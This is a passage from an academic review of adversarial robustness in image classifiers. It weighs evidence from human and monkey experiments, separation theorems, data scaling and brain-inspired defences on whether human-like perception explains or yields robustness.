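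A change this large makes any picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested people on pictures where the same changes had been added upside down. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 did worse on attacked pictures than on clean ones, and 22 did worse than on pictures with the upside-down changes. The second comparison gave a similar result for broccoli and cabbage (23 of 32 people) and a less clear one for spiders and snakes (16 of 24). In another test, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered so that the networks would label it a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the attacker's category more often than chance, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to recognise.

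People given unlimited time were generally not fooled by the same pictures. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain may use the extra time to correct itself through feedback connections that these networks lack. Or people may remain just as vulnerable, but to changes that these networks don't help researchers find. Only the first explanation supports the argument from human vision, and the experiment cannot show which is correct.

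The size of the changes is a further problem. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, calculate that 32/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 budget of 48.7. They note that with a budget above about 20, an attacker can fool people simply by pasting in part of another object. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that subtle changes, which people might well dismiss as flaws in the image, also influence human perception. But an influence is weaker than a mistake, since someone can lean slightly towards "clock" and still call the elephant an elephant.

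Researchers disagree about how similarly people and ordinary networks interpret adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could predict the labels machines would give to adversarial images, from patterns like television static to natural photographs. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found only weak agreement between people and networks, which fell almost to chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. If Dujmović and colleagues are right, ordinary networks are poor stand-ins for people, and attacks computed on those networks don't test human robustness well.

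Adversarially trained networks seem to be much better stand-ins for people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv and colleagues (2023) compared small image changes computed on ordinary networks with ones computed on these robust networks. The changes from ordinary networks left people's answers stable, while those from robust networks strongly disrupted them and could steer people towards a category chosen in advance. People were nearly as sensitive to these changes as the robust networks were. This is the most serious evidence against the premise, because it suggests that people looked robust partly because earlier attacks relied on a bad model of them. These attacks were still transferred from networks to people, so attacks computed on a better model might disrupt people's answers more.

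### Attacks on monkey neurons

Guo and colleagues went a step closer to a white-box attack by putting a monkey's brain in the loop. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) and repeated the following steps over six days:

1. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to predict how each site would respond to a picture.
2. They ran PGD on this model to find small changes that should raise or lower the response of one site.
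3. They showed the monkey the clean and altered pictures and recorded the real responses.
4. They retrained the model on the new recordings.

The attacks improved as the model improved. Changes with an ℓ2 norm of 1 became 2.7 times as effective between the second day and the sixth.

To compare neurons with the units of a network, Guo and colleagues divided the largest change in response by the site's normal variation σ across clean pictures:

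$$\tilde{s}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} |r(x) - r(x+\delta)|\Big]$$

By this measure the neurons were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the common belief that biological vision is more robust. But units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The comparison also favours the neurons, because each network unit faced a full white-box attack with 100 random starts, while the attacks on the neurons relied on an imperfect model and so may have understated their sensitivity.

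A small change to the picture, with an ℓ2 size of about 2.5 (less than two brightness levels per value if spread evenly over a typical ImageNet picture), made a site respond as strongly to its least preferred category as to its favourite. With a change of size 1, the neurons already responded, but people did no better than guessing (51%) when asked whether two pictures were identical.

Guo and colleagues describe this as an apparent paradox, because perception seems robust but its components do not. They suggest that either monkeys are less robust than people assume, or something corrects the errors, across the whole population of neurons or in a later brain area. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox, because a system can be more or less robust than its parts. They assume that the altered pictures did not fool the monkey,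 in which case the brain must spread information about an object's category over many neurons.

The comment's logic is sound, because each attack targeted a single site, and if thousands of neurons contribute to a decision, a large change in one neuron's response may barely affect it. But the assumption about the monkey is untested. The animal only had to keep its eyes still and never reported what it saw, so the study leaves the premise about human robustness open. It does weaken the case for copying IT neuron by neuron, as networks trained on brain recordings partly do.

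### Categories that lie far apart

A mathematical version of the argument avoids these doubts because it doesn't depend on human perception. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a set of images r-separated if any two images from different categories are at least 2r apart. They prove that for any r-separated data, there is a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes of size up to r.

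The proof builds the classifier. Let X_i be the set of all images in category i, and let dist(x, X_i) be the distance from x to the nearest of them. The classifier computes

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, X_i)$$

for every category and picks the smallest. A clean picture of a dog has distance 0 from the dogs and at least 2r from everything else. An attacker who moves the picture by less than r leaves it less than r from the dogs and more than r from every other category, so the answer stays "dog". The guarantee for ABS, the generative classifier for digits, rests on nearly the same reasoning.

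Whether this applies to photographs depends on how far apart the categories are. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images from different categories in four collections, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1:

| Collection | Attack budget ε | Between training images | Between test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
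| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget, as the theorem requires. These figures exclude a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels from the last two collections. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different categories differs by 54 brightness levels in at least one value. If an attacker changes the values in a dog image by up to 8 levels, the result is still at least 46 levels from every cat image in the collection.

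This is a reply to Tsipras and colleagues' theorem. In their toy task the classes overlap, because the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and the noise in the other features has no upper limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. Both theorems are correct, and the dispute is about which one applies to photographs.

The measurements support Yang and colleagues less strongly than the table suggests. The ℓ∞ distance measures only the largest difference among 3,072 values, and two unrelated photographs will almost always differ a lot in at least one of them. Two pictures of different cats would probably pass the same test. The distances therefore show mainly that the collections contain few near-copies, and show little about what separates cats from dogs. Restricted ImageNet also covers only some of ImageNet's categories. A finite sample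 cannot rule out overlap among all possible photographs, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, although it does suggest that close pairs are rare.

### A classifier can exist and still be hard to learn

The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible picture of a dog, but a real training set contains only a few thousand. Suppose a new picture of a cat is 100 levels from the nearest cat in the training set and 90 from the nearest dog. The categories are still well separated, but a classifier that uses the label of the nearest training image labels the clean picture a dog.

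Yang and colleagues found the same difficulty in real networks. Under a 10-step PGD attack, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of its training images correctly but only 43.5% of new ones. Without the attack, its accuracy was 99.8% on the training images and 83.5% on new ones. So the network was large enough to be accurate and robust on the training images, and most of the loss came from failing to generalise.

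If the loss of accuracy comes from poor generalisation, standard methods for improving generalisation should help. Yang and colleagues combined dropout, which switches off random units during training, with TRADES, a version of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against keeping the network's answers stable. On house numbers, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, with a stronger emphasis on stability, it raised clean accuracy only from 84.5% to 84.7% and robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. Clean accuracy there was still nine points below the ordinary network's 93.8%.

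Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023), in *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, propose a different obstacle. A neural network's scores change continuously with the image. Barati and colleagues prove that for some oddly shaped sets of inputs, classifiers that work well in each region cannot be joined into one continuous classifier that works everywhere. They suggest training different networks for different regions, but do not claim to have proved that photographs form such a set. The distance scores in Yang and colleagues' proof are continuous, so where categories are separated, continuity cannot stop a robust and accurate classifier from existing, though it could still make one harder to learn.

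### More images, with or without labels

A shortage of training images is the simplest explanation for poor generalisation. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of training data matters greatly.

In theory, robustness should need more data than accuracy, as a toy problem by Schmidt and colleagues illustrates. Each input is a fixed pattern of numbers, multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), plus random noise. A single labelled example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier. Many of its weights are slightly wrong, but on ordinary inputs these errors mostly cancel. An attacker can change the input so that the errors add up, so a robust classifier needs much more precise weights, which take more examples to learn.

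The additional examples need not have labels. One can train a first classifier on the labelled examples, use it to label the rest, and train a second classifier on everything. *Robust Alignment* includes a proof that, in this toy problem, a number of unlabelled examples proportional to the square root of d can close the gap between ordinary and robust learning. Carmon and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested this approach on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled photographs from the internet and beat the best robust accuracy at the time by more than five percentage points.

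Later researchers replaced collected photographs with generated images, since a diffusion model can produce as many as they want. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used 300 million synthetic images to train the network that leads RobustBench. Another of their networks, trained on synthetic images alone, reached 71.7% robust and 93.27% clean accuracy. Both networks have much higher robust and clean accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' network, which would be hard to explain if every gain in robustness required a loss of clean accuracy.

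The leading network's clean accuracy is about one point below that of RobustBench's ordinary network, but the ordinary network is small and was trained without extra images. The best ordinary networks score almost 100% on CIFAR-10. A fair comparison would train an ordinary network as large as the leading one on the same 300 million images.

### Separate settings for clean and attacked images

Other methods try to get more from the same data by treating clean and attacked images differently. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which does this through normalisation, a step that rescales each unit's activity using its average and spread over a batch of images. Attacked images have different averages from clean ones, and sharing one set of statistics can harm both. AdvProp therefore normalises attacked images separately during training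 but shares all other weights. After training, the network uses only the normalisation for clean images.

AdvProp, which trains on adversarial examples, raised one large network's clean accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 points, and its accuracy on corrupted and difficult photographs by more. Training on attacked images therefore does not in itself reduce accuracy. But these gains, like AligNet's, were measured without an attacker. An attacker would face the network with the settings it uses for clean images, so its higher clean accuracy does not show that it is both accurate and robust.

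*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* shows how much the choice of settings matters. Its network takes the attack budget as an extra input and rescales its internal activity to match it. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD.

| Network | Clean | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 84.1% | 43.1% |
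| New method, set for clean images | 93.9% | 11.7% |
| New method, set for 8/255 | 87.4% | 45.2% |
| New method, told the right budget each time | 93.9% | 45.2% |

The last row assumes that the defender knows whether each image comes from an attacker, which is why it shows almost no trade-off. In practice the defender would have to detect attacks, and the paper leaves that to future work. The fair comparison uses one fixed setting. At 8/255, the method is more accurate than adversarial training by about three points on clean images and two on attacked ones, but it is still nearly eight points less accurate than the ordinary network on clean images.

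MixedNUTS, a method from 2024, needs no such information. It averages the probabilities from an ordinary classifier and a robust one, giving the robust one more weight. Suppose the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. On a clean picture of a cat, the ordinary classifier gives "cat" 98% and "dog" 1%, while the robust one gives "cat" 30% and "dog" 50%. The mixture gives "cat" 57% and "dog" 30%, which corrects the robust classifier's mistake. Under attack, the ordinary classifier gives "dog" 100%, but if the robust one gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, the mixture still gives "cat" 54% and "dog" 43%.

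The mixture fails if the robust classifier is right but unsure. If that classifier gave 60% to "cat" and 30% to "dog", the mixture would label the attacked picture above a dog. Robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, and MixedNUTS transforms their scores to exaggerate this difference. On CIFAR-100, it raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points over the robust classifier alone and lowered robust accuracy under attacks designed for the mixture by 0.87 points. The trade-off therefore remains, though the gain is much larger than the loss.

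### Better than a weaker robust network, or as good as an ordinary one?

Papers on adversarial training often say that they improve or harmonise accuracy on clean and adversarial inputs. Usually they mean that both accuracies are higher than in some earlier robust network. This is useful progress, but the accuracy lost to robustness is the gap in clean accuracy between a robust network and an ordinary one, and that gap can stay large while both figures rise.

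*Robust Alignment* is a typical case. It examines training images so close to the boundary between categories that a perturbation a tenth of the usual size could change the network's answer. Weakening the attacks on these images during training improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness. The paper's method does this and also makes two variants of each image by ordinary means such as cropping, attacks both and blends the results. It trains the network so that its answer to the blend matches the same blend of its answers to the two unattacked variants. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.9% with ordinary adversarial training to 83.7%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.7% to 47.9%. An undefended ResNet-18 reaches about 95% on clean images, so the method recovered less than a tenth of the lost accuracy.

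*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) questions why adversarial training reduces accuracy. When attacked images still fooled an adversarially trained network, the attack had changed the network's raw scores less than it did for images the network classified correctly. Most researchers had assumed that the network had not learned to ignore the changes to the images that fooled it. Wang and Liu argue that it has learned to ignore these changes too well, and no longer uses them to place its decision boundary sensibly. They train the scores to change smoothly and in proportion to the size of the alteration.

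The gains are again small. *Robust Alignment* reports that, on a similar network, Wang and Liu's method had 82.3% accuracy on clean images and 50.8% under AutoAttack, while a version of the newer method had 82.8% and 51.7%. In the same comparison, adversarial training that simply averaged the network's weights over the course of training was more accurate than both on clean images, at 83.5%, but less robust, at 49.9% under AutoAttack.

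*Tug-of-War No More* (Dong and colleagues, 2026) merges the weights of an ordinary and a robust version of a network that combines images and text, without retraining. Simply averaging the weights trades accuracy on ordinary inputs for accuracy on adversarial ones almost linearly. Dong and colleagues instead favour the weights that keep predictions stable for both kinds of input. They report a better balance than earlier methods achieved, though this is again a comparison with other robust networks.

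### How far scale can go

If more data and larger networks have brought most of the progress, they might eventually remove the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality. They fitted the results with a formula of the kind that developers use to plan language models:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

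Here L is the loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked images. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the data, and B and E fall as the synthetic images become more realistic. Larger networks and more images shrink the first two terms but do not change E. The formula also predicted the results for two datasets that were not used to fit it.

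The previous leading network was too large for the number of images it had trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored about one point higher under attack.

The long-range prediction is less encouraging, with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelling off near 90% even with perfectly realistic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times more computation than the leading network used, so the prediction extends far beyond the data. It also assumes the same kind of network and training. A more efficient method could change the curve, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for one.

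Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the success rate of their attacks by about 3 points on average, and ten times as many weights lowered it by about 13. Some networks trained on smaller, carefully selected collections were more robust than others trained on far more data. The "attacks" were visible patterns, corruptions and changes of style, with no budget and no search for the weak points of a particular network. The results therefore do not extend Bartoldson and colleagues' curve, and they are better evidence about distribution shift than about adversarial examples.

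#### Images that no longer show their label

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether people would do better than the predicted 90%. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of those images, then the clean versions. They were right on about 64% of the attacked images, an accuracy 25% lower than on the clean ones. If people got all the other 7,371 images right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%.

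In many cases the attack had apparently changed what the picture showed. The researchers classed 727 images as invalid, meaning that no person confidently gave the original label and at most one of the four raters (three people and GPT-4) gave it at all. In 39% of these images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

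This is a small study, and all three people belonged to the research team. They saw the clean versions second, so familiarity may have helped them there. They also got more than a tenth of the clean versions wrong, so some of the invalid images were probably hard to recognise before the attack. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling may be a coincidence, since the ceiling comes from extending a curve and the 90.46% depends on which images fooled one network. The attacks targeted that network and not the raters, so people might do worse against attacks aimed at them. The finding agrees with that of Gaziv and colleagues, whose image changes also came from robust networks.

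The separation theorem and Yang and colleagues' measurements imply that a classifier with 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 could exist. But if the small changes that the benchmark allows can also alter what people see, that classifier would have to answer "horse" for some altered pictures in which most people no longer see a horse. A classifier that saw exactly as people do would answer differently, and the benchmark would count its answer as an error.

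## Whether likeness to humans is what makes a classifier robust

Robustness on a benchmark and likeness to humans are different properties, but one could still bring about much of the other. It is easy to confuse three claims about the link, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- Human-like networks tend to be robust. To test this, researchers need many networks and a measure of both properties for each.
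- Making a network more human-like makes it more robust. This takes an experiment in which one network receives something human, such as brain recordings, and a control network receives everything except the human part.
- Making a network more robust makes it more human-like. This takes a comparison of robust and ordinary networks on how well they match people or brains.

A correlation between robustness and likeness to humans may not show that the likeness causes the robustness. In Shao and colleagues' work on spatial frequency, for example, the more robust networks relied more on the frequency band that people use, but steering networks towards that band made them less robust.

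### Do human-like networks tend to be robust?

Hoak and colleagues took their 144 networks from Brain-Score, a public platform that tests how closely networks resemble primate vision. Its neural tests compare a network's activity with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and its behavioural tests compare a network's answers and errors with people's. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy under AutoAttack was explained by the average score on each group of tests.

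| Average similarity to | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Only the 9.4%, 4.0% and 5.7% figures are statistically significant. The link is weak for the smallest changes and fades as the changes grow. Hoak and colleagues deliberately kept all three budgets well below the usual one so that they could compare a wide range of robust accuracies instead of getting zero for each.

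A conference abstract, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, describes a similar mismatch. Its networks predicted how high-level areas of the human brain would respond to new images, with correlations above 0.46. Yet attacks at 3/255, too small for people to notice, often changed the predictions greatly. A network can therefore predict brain responses to ordinary pictures well without being stable under small changes to them. It is less certain that the brain's own responses would have stayed the same, since Guo and colleagues found that single neurons in monkeys are quite sensitive to such changes.

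#### Choosing the best tests afterwards

Some individual tests predicted robustness better than the averages did. At 1/255, the neural test that best predicted robustness measured how closely a network matches V2's responses to natural-looking textures. Tests of whether a network classifies by shape when an object's shape and texture conflict also remained fairly strongly correlated with robustness. Among the neural tests, those based on fMRI tended to have the most negative correlations with robustness, even though other studies made networks more robust by matching fMRI recordings. Hoak and colleagues conclude that training networks to process shape and texture as people do is a promising way to make them robust.

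Hoak and colleagues picked out these tests after seeing the results. With 105 tests and three budgets there are 315 correlations, and about 16 of them would pass the usual 5% threshold even if no test had anything to do with robustness. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the strongest ones. Among 144 unrelated networks, the largest of 105 chance correlations would typically be a little over 0.2, while the scale on their chart runs to 0.4. But the networks in such a collection are far from unrelated, so chance correlations could be larger, and even a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in ranking.

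Many of the networks share a design or a training method. When Hoak and colleagues plotted the networks by their test scores, the robust ones formed a tight cluster, which the researchers take as a sign that a specific kind of likeness to humans leads to robustness. Another possible explanation is that most networks in the cluster had adversarial training. Any side effect of that training would then predict robustness across the whole collection, whether or not the side effect contributed to it.

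An earlier version of the study by Hoak and colleagues, with 118 networks, shows how easily such patterns shift. In that version, correlations with the neural tests stayed steady and positive as the attack grew stronger, while correlations with tests of accuracy on various kinds of images varied widely. The final version reports the reverse. The V2 texture test and the shape tests stood out in both versions, which is encouraging, but the two sets of networks probably overlap a great deal. A better check would be to choose the tests using one set of networks and then use them to predict the robustness of another.

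In at least one direct test, shape preference also gave Orhan and Lake's network no protection against white-box attacks. This preference may correlate with robustness only because adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape.

### Does making a network human-like make it robust?

A defence that trains a network on brain recordings gives it a second task, targets with particular statistics, and information about each picture, some of which may be specific to brains. Only a benefit from the brain-specific information would support the claim that likeness to humans makes a classifier robust. Different controls are needed to rule out the other explanations.

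Training a classifier on random targets as a second task tests whether the extra task itself affects robustness. Using shuffled brain recordings as the targets also tests whether the signal's statistics have an effect. Such controls made classifiers somewhat more robust in Guo and colleagues' EEG study but not in Shao and colleagues' fMRI study.

*Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) compared networks trained with real and with shuffled recordings from monkey V1. After 100 rounds of training, their clean accuracy differed by less than 0.4%, but the networks trained with real recordings were more robust to attack. Part of the robustness therefore depended on what the neurons had responded to, but the improvement in accuracy did not. The recordings covered only about a hundred neurons from each monkey, and the monkeys were under anaesthetic and looking at things they may never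 have seen before, such as European landmarks.

Correct pairing gives the network information about the right picture, but that information need not come from a brain. *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* trained networks to reproduce how similarly the visual cortex of mice responded to pairs of pictures. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) computes the similarities from the pictures' pixels instead and reports comparable robustness.

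This control is the most useful of the group because it keeps information about each picture and removes only the brain data. In the 2019 study, networks trained on mouse data did better on noisy pictures than the control networks, but that did not prove that the mouse data were necessary.

However, the pixel study used only weak attacks, namely random noise and one-step changes of up to 0.02 (about 5/255) computed on another network. A white-box attack of that size might reduce both methods to zero accuracy. The paper also says that its method falls short of the best defences.

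Peterson and colleagues compared human labels with generic soft labels, but their networks were only 1% accurate under PGD attacks, so there is hardly any robustness to explain. AligNet was not tested against adversarial attacks.

When a defence is more robust, the part modelled on humans is often not the main reason. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex*, for example, most of VOneNet's robustness came from noise. Brain data may add some robustness against small changes, but the controls have not shown that this is due to likeness to a brain.

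### Does making a network robust make it human-like?

There is better evidence that robust training makes networks more human-like. It comes from two kinds of image made using a network, one to test what the network is sensitive to and the other to test what it ignores.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* tested how sensitive people are to adversarial changes in images. Gaziv and colleagues altered people's answers with changes computed on robust networks, but not with changes computed on ordinary ones. The 119 participants saw each animal picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, changes guided by a robust network stopped people from naming the original animal about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from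 guessing. Blending in a real picture of the target animal, within the same budget, had no such effect.

These changes are fairly large. Spread evenly, a budget of 30 is about 20 brightness levels per value, and it is ten times the budget used to train the most effective guide. People who called an altered dog a crab had probably seen something crab-like in it. The experiment therefore shows that robust networks respond to many of the features people use, while ordinary networks do not reliably do so. The match was incomplete, since people typically needed a change about twice as large as a second robust network did before their answers changed. Training with a larger budget did not always improve the match, as a guide trained with a budget of 3 changed people's answers more efficiently than guides trained with 1 or 10.

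#### Images that look the same to a network

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested what networks ignore. They started with random noise and adjusted it until a chosen layer of the network responded almost exactly as it did to a real picture:

$$\min_{x'} \frac{\|f_k(x') - f_k(x)\|_2}{\|f_k(x)\|_2}$$

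Here x is the real picture, f_k is the activity at layer k, and x′ is the image that began as noise, called a model metamer. From layer k onwards the network responds the same way to both images, so it gives them the same label. If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should be able to recognise x′ too.

When people had to choose among 16 categories, their accuracy on metamers from the last layers of ordinary networks fell almost to chance, and many of these images looked like noise. Metamers from a network trained to rely on shape were no easier to recognise. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable in every network tested, while training on random changes of the same size did not. This well-matched control links the improvement to the adversarial part of the training. Even so, metamers from the last layers remained harder to recognise than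 real pictures.

The recognisability of a network's metamers depended much more on how the network had been trained than on how robust it was. Across 26 networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but most of this came from the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

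Feather and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet, an older image network, that were about equally robust. One had the VOneBlock, and the other smoothed its signals before shrinking them, a standard step in signal processing that many networks leave out. The smoothed version had much more recognisable metamers, so by this test the version modelled on the brain was less human-like.

### Images made to divide robust networks

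Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four robust ImageNet networks with controversial stimuli, a harder test designed to elicit disagreement. The networks' accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

In earlier experiments by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, images made to divide two robust networks often looked like nothing at all to people. Reznik and colleagues avoided this by searching among the images that BigGAN, an image generator, can produce. For two networks f₁ and f₂ and two categories A and B, they looked for a generator input u that minimises

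$$L(u) = -\log f_1(A \mid x(u)) - \log f_2(B \mid x(u))$$

where x(u) is the generated image. The loss is low only if the first network is confident of A and the second is confident of B. The search tries many inputs at a time and moves towards the better ones. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot affect it.

The 1,008 images covered six pairs of networks and eight categories, such as lion and race car, with three images for each combination. Sixty people judged 168 images each, choosing between the two categories and rating their confidence, so ten people saw each image.

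| Network | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

Guessing would predict a person's answer 50% of the time, while the majority choice of the other nine people predicted it at least 85.0% of the time. The networks did no better on images where all ten people agreed, or on answers people said they were certain of. In an analysis that took confidence into account, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L weakly matched people.

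The design partly explains this result. The two networks give opposite answers on every image, so each person must agree with exactly one of them, and the four scores have to average about 50%. But individual scores could still have been far from 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose judgements followed one of the networks, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. A human-like network would also have scored well above 50%.

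The near-chance scores therefore show that none of the four networks was much closer to people than the others. They don't measure how far all four are from people, because even networks that nearly always agreed with people would score about 50% if the search found the rare cases where they didn't.

The results for 17 other robust networks are more informative because these networks had no part in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. None of the 17 matched people as well as the majority vote did. Neither clean accuracy nor accuracy under PGD significantly predicted which networks matched people better, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a moderate link.

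This comparison is still somewhat unfair to the networks. The search chose images that confuse robust networks, and the other 17 networks may share some of their weaknesses. Nobody searched for images that confuse particular people, and Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that people might have similar individual weaknesses.

All 21 networks in the study were robust, so it cannot show whether adversarial training made them more human-like than ordinary networks. Experiments by Golan and colleagues suggest that it may have. When an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one disagreed about how to classify their small images, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one.

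### Decisions in monkey cortex

Brain recordings allow a different comparison. Two observers can be equally good at telling cars from planes and yet find different pictures difficult. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, measured whether networks and monkeys find the same pictures difficult:

1. For a pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the direction in an observer's neural activity that best separates the two. The observer could be a monkey or a network.
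2. They gave each picture a score for how far it lies along that direction. A plane with a score near the middle is one that the observer could easily take for a car.
3. They correlated two observers' scores across the pictures within each category, then averaged the results over all pairs of categories.

Noise in the recordings would make any two observers look less alike than they are. To correct for this, Qian and colleagues split each observer's neurons or units into two halves and divided the correlation between observers by the correlation between halves:

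$$\rho = \frac{r_{\text{between observers}}}{r_{\text{between halves}}}$$

If two observers correlate at 0.3, but even the halves of a single observer correlate at only 0.6, the corrected value is 0.5.

One monkey's recordings from V4 and IT had a correlation of 0.57 with another's. The average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29 for 43 ordinary ImageNet networks and 0.27 for nine adversarially trained ones, so adversarial training did not make the networks more like the monkeys. It did make them more like one another, with an average correlation of 0.69. Adversarial training seems to lead networks of different designs to a shared solution that differs from the monkeys'.

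The study covers only two monkeys, with about a hundred neurons recorded from each, and both animals looked at the pictures without having to classify them. It also measures only one of several kinds of likeness. In the VOneNet study, adversarially trained networks were the best at predicting responses in V1, an earlier visual area. Both findings can be correct, since a network might respond to edges and textures much as V1 does and still separate cars from planes differently from the brain.

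Other measures of likeness also disagree. Feather and colleagues found no significant link between how recognisable a network's metamers were and how well the network predicted brain responses. *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) tracked a version of CLIP through training. The network's agreement with people's ratings of image quality peaked early and then fell. Over the same period, it came to rely less on texture, which made it more human-like in another respect, and random noise harmed its accuracy less. The study covers only one network and tests random noise rather than adversarial attacks, but it shows why a claim that robust networks are "human-like" means little unless it names the measure.

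### Why both sets of findings can be true

Robust networks can guide changes that alter what people see, yet still classify many images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training, which trains the network to give the right label to every image within the budget of each training picture. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the largest change allowed at 4/255 has an ℓ2 size of about 6, while Gaziv and colleagues put the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures at about 130. Adversarial training therefore directly constrains the network's answers only in small regions around photographs, not in the much larger space between them. The controversial images could come from anywhere in that space.

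Even for images close to a photograph, robustness covers only one kind of error, in which small changes that people ignore alter the network's label. A robust network can still be insensitive to differences that people notice, so it can give the same label to two images that look completely different to a person. Metamers reveal this second kind of error, which helps explain why two equally robust networks can differ so much in how recognisable their metamers are.

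The size of the budget cannot be the whole explanation, though. Gaziv and colleagues also started from random noise, far from any photograph, and produced images that people assigned to the chosen category 70% of the time. So the resemblance between robust networks and people extends beyond the regions that adversarial training covers.

The results also depend on the aim of the search. Suppose people agree with a robust network on 60% of the images it confidently calls dogs. Someone who uses the network to generate dogs will often get images that people also call dogs, while someone who searches for disagreements will keep finding images from the other 40%. The agreements show that the network and people have something in common, but the disagreements show that they draw the boundaries between categories differently.

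Generative classifiers might have more human-like decision boundaries, since they predicted people's judgements best in the earlier experiments on small images. Reznik and colleagues suggest this idea for future work, but nobody has yet tested it on ImageNet categories.

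## Whether the gains extend to other tasks and senses

Most of the evidence so far comes from one task, naming the main object in a small or well-centred photograph. People also use vision to read, count and judge distances. If a defence works because it captures something general about human perception, it should help with those tasks too, and a similar defence might work for hearing.

A defence's gains can extend in four ways, and success in one is only weak evidence of success in the others:

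- To new attacks, with the task and the images unchanged. Researchers have tested this most often. ABS held up under two of three norms, but only on handwritten digits, while "Ensemble everything everywhere" lost most of its robustness to attacks designed for it.
- To new images. Networks matched to monkey IT stayed more robust on pictures in a new style, but not on new kinds of object. CIFAR10H labels and AligNet improved accuracy on unfamiliar images, though with no attacker involved.
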